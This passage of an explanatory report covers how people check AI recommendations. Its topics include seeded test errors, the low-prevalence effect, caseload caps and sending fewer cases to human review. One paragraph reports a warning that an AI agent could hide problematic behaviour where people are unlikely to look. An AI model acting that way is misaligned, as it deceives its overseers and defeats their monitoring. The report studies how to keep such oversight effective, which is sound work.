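A cytologist who reads 95 cases a day would need more than ten weeks to see 100 seeds if one case in 50 were seeded. Scoring the whole team takes much less time. If 25 reviewers each see 20 seeds and together catch 450 of the 500, the team's detection rate is probably between 87% and 93%. An employer could also compare detection rates between the first and last hours of a shift, or between light and heavy days, and use the results to set a caseload limit. Seeds are better suited to setting that limit than to deciding whether one reviewer should lose pay.

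### People miss more when errors are rare

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment to examine it, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A good AI system's errors are also rare, so as the system improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, though they may still miss fewer in total.

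The low-prevalence effect is mostly a change in how readily people report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one, but they could distinguish targets from other items about as well as before. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which suggests that the average is somewhat exaggerated. The shift was also larger when people received feedback after every answer, perhaps because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, breaks or more varied work may help more than telling people to report anything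 doubtful.

Seeds can counteract the effect by making targets more common. Becker and colleagues had students look for the letter T among L-like shapes, with a T in one display out of ten. The researchers then added seed displays, many or all of which contained a T, and showed the students where it was after they had answered. With the seeds, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments had two possible targets, T and O. When every seed contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other. When 80% of the seeds contained one letter, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose by 3 points, which could be chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the commonly seeded letter.

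In Wolfe's earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that helped, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task produced almost no false alarms to begin with, so the result may not apply to harder work.

An employer who seeds errors therefore changes the behaviour it wants to measure. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the employer seeds errors in another 2%, reviewers see errors about three times as often. Their detection rate may hold only while the seeding continues. An inspector who seeds errors for only a week will probably overestimate how well reviewers do for the rest of the year.

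The seeds also have to resemble the AI's real errors. If a laboratory planted harmless cells in the gallery row for high-grade lesions, its cytologists would probably get better at spotting them. That would not help them catch slides whose abnormal cells the software leaves out of the gallery, and it might draw their attention away from those slides. To test for those omissions, the laboratory would need slides from known cancers with the abnormal cells removed from the gallery, so that a cytologist could find them only by looking at the whole slide.

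Seeds could also make operators lose trust in the AI, as Bainbridge warned. Airports reduce this risk by revealing each fake as soon as a screener detects it. But Buser and colleagues pass on a warning that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake.

### Warning signs during a shift

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires, and that employers should watch for signs of decline. One sign is that review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Another is that people disagree with the agent less and less. They also suggest using a missed seed to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Their position paper doesn't test these triggers.

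Both warning signs can have innocent causes, since people get faster with practice and should disagree less with an agent that has improved. Fatigue may also lower acceptance. When Mitchell and colleagues discuss tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue, they cite Ancker's study, in which clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they saw more of them per visit. An alarm triggered only by rising acceptance would miss a tired reviewer who dismisses everything.

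A missed seed is better evidence, but one miss is not much to go on. If a reviewer misses 10% of seeds when she is alert and 30% when she is tired, and is tired for a fifth of her working time, the chance that she is tired when she misses one is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 43%

She is more likely to be alert than tired. A ten-minute break is still sensible because it loses little time if she didn't need it, but retraining her after a single miss would usually be a waste. With only about two seeds a day, as in the cytology example, she could be tired for hours before seeing one.

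Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, reviewers can look for signs that a case is a seed (a case planted to test them) and check only those cases carefully.

The AI could also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what people are unlikely to inspect could hide its problematic behaviour there. Seeded errors copied from an older system's mistakes would then make people seem better at supervising the new system than they are.

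### Paying people to stay vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. In a simplified example, an employer can't see whether a reviewer checks each case, only whether the result turns out to be right, so it pays her a bonus for every right result. Checking catches every error but takes effort that she values at 10 cents a case. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in one case out of a hundred, checking raises her chance by only 1 percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $10. A reviewer who checks gets every case right and earns the bonus each time, so the employer pays ten times as much for her vigilance with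 the better AI.

An employer can pay a reviewer for catching seeded errors because it knows where they are. If 2% of cases are seeds, a bonus of $5 for each one she catches makes checking worth 10 cents a case, however rare the AI's own errors become. The employer pays only for the seeds, so its average cost is also 10 cents a case. This works only if she can't tell the seeds from real cases. She must also lose money for rejecting correct recommendations, or she could earn every bonus by rejecting everything.

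However, money may not fully make up for a target's rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when the more valuable target was also the rarer one, rarity affected performance more than the reward did.

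## Can these numeric limits be applied to AI decision support?

Numeric limits from older kinds of work, such as 100 slides a day or ten alarms in ten minutes, depend on facts about the original job. An employer could use one to cap the number of AI recommendations that one person checks, but it is only useful if much the same facts hold for that work.

### Conditions for borrowing a number

A numeric limit needs a unit of work that someone can count. An insurance claim is a reasonable unit, but a coding agent's permission request is a poor one because it can cover a single command or a script that runs fifty. People also repackage work to suit the count. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the European Patent Office began charging extra in 2008 for applications with many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects). Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

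The units counted should also be similarly difficult, or the cap should adjust for the differences. *Radiologist burnout* describes a radiologist's workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of the examinations they read in a given time, so a cap on cases controls only the number.

There should be evidence that people doing this job make more errors as their load rises. This is the hardest condition for AI-assisted review to meet, because the experiments on time pressure didn't vary the daily caseload.

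A limit that depends on the software also applies only while the software stays much the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An employer that switched from the second system to the first would give its reviewers about a third more work.

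Finally, an inspector has to be able to verify the count without taking the employer's word for it.

The table shows how five of the older limits would do if an employer applied them to people who check AI recommendations.

| | Duty hours | Alarms per ten minutes | Aircraft in a sector | Minutes of X-ray images | Slides per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable unit | Yes, but hours, not decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, but minutes, not images | Yes |
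| Similar difficulty | No | No | Partly; newer models allow for complexity | No | Partly; weights allow for the type of review |
| Evidence linking load to error | Good for fatigue, weak for the exact limit | Weak; mostly response times | Weak; mostly estimates of working time | Conflicting | Weak; mainly two small studies |
| Still valid when the software changes | Yes | No | Only after recalculation | Uncertain | Only with new weights |
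| Count an inspector can verify | Yes, from time records | Yes, if operators can't hide alarms | Yes, from system logs | Yes, from log-in times | Yes, if records show the type of review |
| Worth borrowing | The number | The practice of removing needless alerts | The method of adding up task times | Regular breaks | The method of weighting cases |

Only the duty-hour limits can be applied with roughly the same numbers, because someone who has been awake for 20 hours is tired whatever they are checking. But those limits don't cap how many cases a person reviews. To set that cap, an employer would do better to borrow the methods behind other limits than their numbers. Air traffic planners limit how much of the time a controller is busy, and the cytology rule gives different weights to different kinds of review.

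### A cap for a triage desk

Suppose a hospital uses AI to rate referral letters as urgent or routine, and nurses check each rating against the letter. After breaks and other duties, a nurse has 6.5 hours a day for this work. If she should be busy for at most 70% of that time, she has

6.5 × 60 × 0.7 = 273 minutes

The hospital times nurses who work carefully with no queue waiting. They need 2 minutes for 80% of the letters and 8 minutes for the other 20%, so the average letter takes

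0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 minutes

and the cap is 273 / 3.2, or 85 letters a day.

The calculation is less certain than it looks, because the 70% ceiling comes from air traffic planning and a short missile simulation, and nobody has tested it on people who check AI ratings. A ceiling of 60% would give a cap of 73 letters, and a ceiling of 90% would give a cap of 109. Even with the ceiling at 70%, the cap falls to 71 if difficult letters rise from 20% to 30% of the total.

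If the hospital improves the software so that it highlights the relevant sentences, and each easy letter takes only 1.5 minutes, the average drops to 2.8 minutes and the cap rises to 97. If the hospital instead lets the AI handle all the easy letters alone, every remaining letter takes 8 minutes and the cap falls to 34. The old cap of 85 would then allow a caseload that needs more than 11 hours of careful review a day.

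A cap in minutes deals with this better than a cap on the number of letters. Each easy letter uses 2 of the nurse's 273 minutes and each difficult one uses 8, much as the FDA counts slides. But it has the same weakness as the FDA's count, since a nurse who has fallen behind can save 6 minutes by treating a difficult letter as an easy one.

### When careless checking raises the cap

The easy letters might also take 1.5 minutes because the nurses have stopped reading them properly. The timing records would look the same, so a hospital that based its cap on them would still raise it to 97. The nurses would then have less time per letter and hurry more, and their shorter times would seem to justify raising the cap again.

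A cap based on how long people currently spend on each case can be much higher than one based on how long careful review takes. When people don't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company suing them can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour made without hearing from them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attorneys at a Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Research assistants who applied written guidelines to such cases took 14.1 minutes per case. With 273 minutes a day, the cap would be 68 cases at the attorneys' pace and 19 at the research assistants' pace.

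The four-minute reviews evidently missed defects. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt that was too old, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the researchers audited. Still, 14.1 minutes may be more than the court's attorneys need, because the assistants were law students, and attorneys who have handled hundreds of these cases probably know where to look in a 55-page file.

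In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a hidden defect in an AI agent's work generally spent more time on the task and paused more often without typing. Some of that extra time may have gone into dealing with the defect after they found it, so slower work isn't necessarily more careful. Still, a hospital that bases its cap on the fastest nurses' times could easily be basing it on the nurses who miss the most errors.

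One solution is to use timings only from periods when reviewers also caught most of the seeded errors, and to raise the cap only if they keep catching them. Faster review can also be more accurate. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that recommends whether each legal requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on, then had 66 law students review cases, half of them with its help. The students with the assistant spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. If careful review at the court became faster by the same proportion, it would take about 10.4 minutes, and a gain in accuracy would justify raising the cap from 19 to 26.

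### Cases that arrive faster than people can check them

A cap on review doesn't reduce the number of cases that come in. If 100 letters arrive each day for each nurse and she may check 85, the backlog grows by 15 a day. After 20 working days, 300 letters are waiting for each nurse, or about three and a half days' work. The hospital could put the letters that the AI rated urgent at the front of the queue, but then the urgent letters it wrongly rated routine, which the check is meant to catch, would wait longest.

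One solution is to hire more reviewers, which is sometimes affordable. The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 of these debt cases a year to its staff. If each reviewer spends 273 minutes a day on review, 220 days a year, the court would need two full-time reviewers at four minutes per case and seven at 14.1 minutes. The five extra salaries are a modest cost for a court of that size, given that the researchers estimate it may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments in such cases every year.

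The problem is harder to solve in radiology. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* reports that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, that this shortfall is expected to reach 40% by 2028, and that some 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. With this shortage and backlog, a cap could cause more harm through delay than it prevents by making each reading a little more careful.

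The shortage may also get worse for mathematical reasons, as Hiroki Naito argues in *Flow-by-Flow*. AI makes it cheap to produce more patent applications, court filings and papers, so the load (the number of outputs times the review time for each) can grow by a percentage each year. Institutions tend to add reviewers at a steadier pace. The load catches up with capacity after t years, when

W₀(1 + g)ᵗ = C₀(1 + at)

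Here W₀ is the present load, g is its annual growth rate, C₀ is the present capacity and a is the share of present capacity that the institution adds each year. The load eventually exceeds the capacity, however much capacity the institution starts with. For example, if an institution has twice the capacity it needs and adds 10% of its original staff every year, while the load grows at 30% a year, it runs out of spare capacity after 3.9 years.

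Adding capacity all at once buys surprisingly little time. If load grows at 30% and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling capacity postpones the shortage by

ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years

Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would add only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective in the long run, since reducing it from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the remaining time. Naito therefore favours limits on how much each person can submit, along with a cap on total review time.

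Naito acknowledges that the model is uncalibrated, and the 30% growth rate is an example rather than a measurement. The result also depends on the number of reviewers growing more slowly than the number of cases. An institution can hire reviewers in proportion to its cases if each case brings in a fee that covers its review and the institution can find enough people.

Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit more work. It doesn't apply to a hospital whose staff use AI to diagnose patients, because the hospital controls its caseload and may be able to keep up. The triage desk is probably exempt for the same reason, but the Los Angeles court isn't, since companies that buy debts can use AI to file more lawsuits. Exempt workplaces can still get busier. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* predicts that over the next five years, growth in the number of scans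 will probably cancel out the time AI saves radiologists.

### Arguments for a fixed cap

A fixed cap works even if nobody knows how well people are checking. An inspector only has to compare the workload with the cap, and a nurse can refuse the 86th letter without proving that she is overloaded. A cap can also take effect before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents can overwhelm the people who review their work long before a specific failure gets through. In that case, an employer who waits for bad results will act too late. With a cap, the employer could slow or pause the agents as soon as the caseload reaches it.

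Even a crude cap would prevent the most extreme workloads. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months averaged nearly 3,000 each working day. A cap of 1,000 a day would be far more generous than the standards in other case-review jobs, but it would still have prevented about two-thirds of those denials.

A cap close to what careful people can manage is riskier, because managers may treat it as the expected output. A hospital whose nurses check 60 letters a day might take a legal maximum of 85 as permission to ask for 25 more. Workers may also treat the cap as a target themselves, as the cytologists in Indianapolis did. The temptation is strongest if people can go home once they reach the number. An employer can reduce it by keeping working hours the same however fast people finish, and by judging nurses on the errors they catch.

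The more serious objection is that a single limit has to suit everyone, when some nurses could safely check 110 letters and others would start missing things at 60. Regulators could set separate caps for each kind of work, but they would have to revise them with every major change in the software. The FDA took seven years to settle how laboratories should count slides from the first imaging machine, and AI developers now release new models every few months.

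### Limits tied to measured performance

The alternative is to let people handle as many cases as they can while still catching enough errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) shows how to write such a standard. The organisation chooses the share of errors that reviewers may miss, ε, and the share of correct outputs that they may wrongly reject, α. The reviewers' discrimination, or ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, then has to be at least

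d′ = z(1 − α) + z(1 − ε)

A reviewer who must catch 80% of errors and may reject only 5% of correct outputs needs a d′ of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49. The hypothetical cytologist with 200 slides had a d′ of 0.98, so at the same 5% false alarm rate she would catch only about a quarter of the errors.

Under the proposal, organisations would also test people with and without their usual automated checks. In its worked example, staff catch 91.1% of errors when a second piece of software helps them check and 50.0% when it is switched off. An organisation that tested them only with the software on would see a reassuring score but not know how much of it depended on the software.

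A performance limit measures how well people catch errors, which is what matters, and it can adjust when the software changes. If an update makes errors harder to spot, the detection rate falls and so does the permitted caseload. The limit also gives employers a reason to improve screens and training, since better checking would let them legally raise the caseload.

A limit based on how many seeded errors a reviewer catches is much harder to enforce than a limit on the number of cases. An employer needs hundreds of seeded errors to judge one person reliably, and has an incentive to make them easy to spot. A clinic with three reviewers may never collect enough results to tell whether a good month was due to luck, but it can count cases from the first day.

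A regulator could combine a cap with a performance test, much as the FAA does for airlines. Every employer would start with a conservative cap, and those that wanted to exceed it would have to show that their reviewers still caught enough planted errors, chosen by an outside body. Small employers would stay under the cap without running any tests. The test would need an absolute detection standard, because an employer that only had to match the results at the existing cap could pass even if reviewers missed too many errors at both workloads.

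### Sending fewer cases to people

Both kinds of limit assume that a person looks at every recommendation. An employer can instead let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with online participants who judged whether statements were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each statement a probability of being true.

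When participants decided every case and could see this probability, they were right 73.3% of the time. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and participants decided only the uncertain ones, accuracy was 74.9%, and human time averaged over all the statements fell from 45 seconds to 20. Participants had lowered accuracy on the confident cases, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Showing them the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, reports a similar finding from an earlier experiment. Unless people can learn to use the predictions better, the best design usually gives a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

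This reduces the caseload without asking anyone to work faster. But the employer has to know that the AI's confidence is justified, and checking that also takes human work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets out a method for automating as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among the automated answers below a chosen limit. The method relies on experts to evaluate some of the AI's answers first, and the paper derives a minimum amount of human effort that any such method requires.

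Another option is to divide each case and have people judge only parts of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studied reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference, with each review broken down into ten aspects. Human answers on two or three well-chosen aspects, combined with the AI's assessment, predicted a paper's average score almost as well as human answers on all ten. The AI alone was off by about 0.70 points on average, compared with less than 0.50 for the full set of human answers. This comparison favors the human answers because they came from the same reviewers who gave the scores. When the answers and scores came from different reviewers, a single reviewer usually predicted the score less well than the AI did, and combining the two was again better.

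Some redesigns improve the human check on AI without saving any work. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The first person doesn't see the AI's recommendation, so she can't simply approve it. But if she and the AI disagree on 15% of cases, the employer needs 115 human judgements for every 100 cases. Mistakes that both of them make also go uncorrected.

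Breast screening programmes that already use two readers can save work by replacing one of them with software. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reports that the programme in New South Wales, Australia, now does this for women having their first mammogram. Callbacks for further tests fell by 20% during the rollout. That is good if the women who weren't called back were healthy, but the callback figure alone can't show this.

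All these designs have drawbacks for the people who remain. If the AI takes the easy cases, reviewers see only difficult ones, which take longer. *Radiologist burnout* adds that reading many normal scans helps radiologists remember what normal anatomy looks like. A department that automates those readings might save an hour a day now but have less reliable radiologists in ten years.

### Letting the AI decide alone

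If the software is better than the person checking it, the check may do more harm than good. *Humanwashing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people and gained accuracy where it wasn't. But an employer doesn't always know in advance which is better, and this can differ between types of case.

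Recent experiments support the same conclusion, but less firmly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who used conventional resources got 75% of diagnoses right. Those who worked with an AI system got 85% right when it gave its opinion before theirs and 82% when it gave it after. The AI alone got 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams. Agarwal and colleagues also used their earlier participants' behaviour to estimate how their fact-checking results would change with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not run the experiment again. They estimated that the best design would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

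The evidence from medical practice is stronger. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women that tested a method in which no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI rated low risk, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with standard double reading, and they found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 with standard reading. Radiologists also read every mammogram in the standard way, so the comparison included any cancers they found among those the AI had rated low risk.

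The new method also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's test of being no worse than standard reading. Some of the time saved on reading would therefore go into examining healthy women. Radiologists still read the cases most likely to contain cancer, so the trial supports removing them only from the easy cases. The best evidence for removing them from screening altogether is a trial described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, in which AI alone found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%.

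People can still help when the AI is more accurate than they are. In the Los Angeles study, the AI assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven legal requirements, but students who used it caught most of its mistakes and were slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven. This advantage was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to compare the AI alone with reviewers who use it before removing the reviewers. The students may have done better than the assistant because it quoted passages they could look up in seconds, while many other systems offer no quick way to check an answer.

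An employer who stops checking every case can still check a random sample. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a day. If each nurse can check 85 a day, it needs 12 nurses to check them all. If nurses carefully check 300 letters chosen at random and find no wrong ratings, the AI's error rate is probably below 1%. Checking the sample takes one nurse about three and a half days, and the hospital could repeat it every month and after each software update.

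But an error rate of 1% would still mean ten wrong ratings a day, and checking a sample would catch hardly any of them before they affected a patient. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong rating causes. If someone with a sore knee waits an extra week, the hospital can reasonably spend the nurses' time elsewhere. For letters that describe a possible cancer, the hospital could have a nurse read every one that the AI rated routine, and sample the rest.
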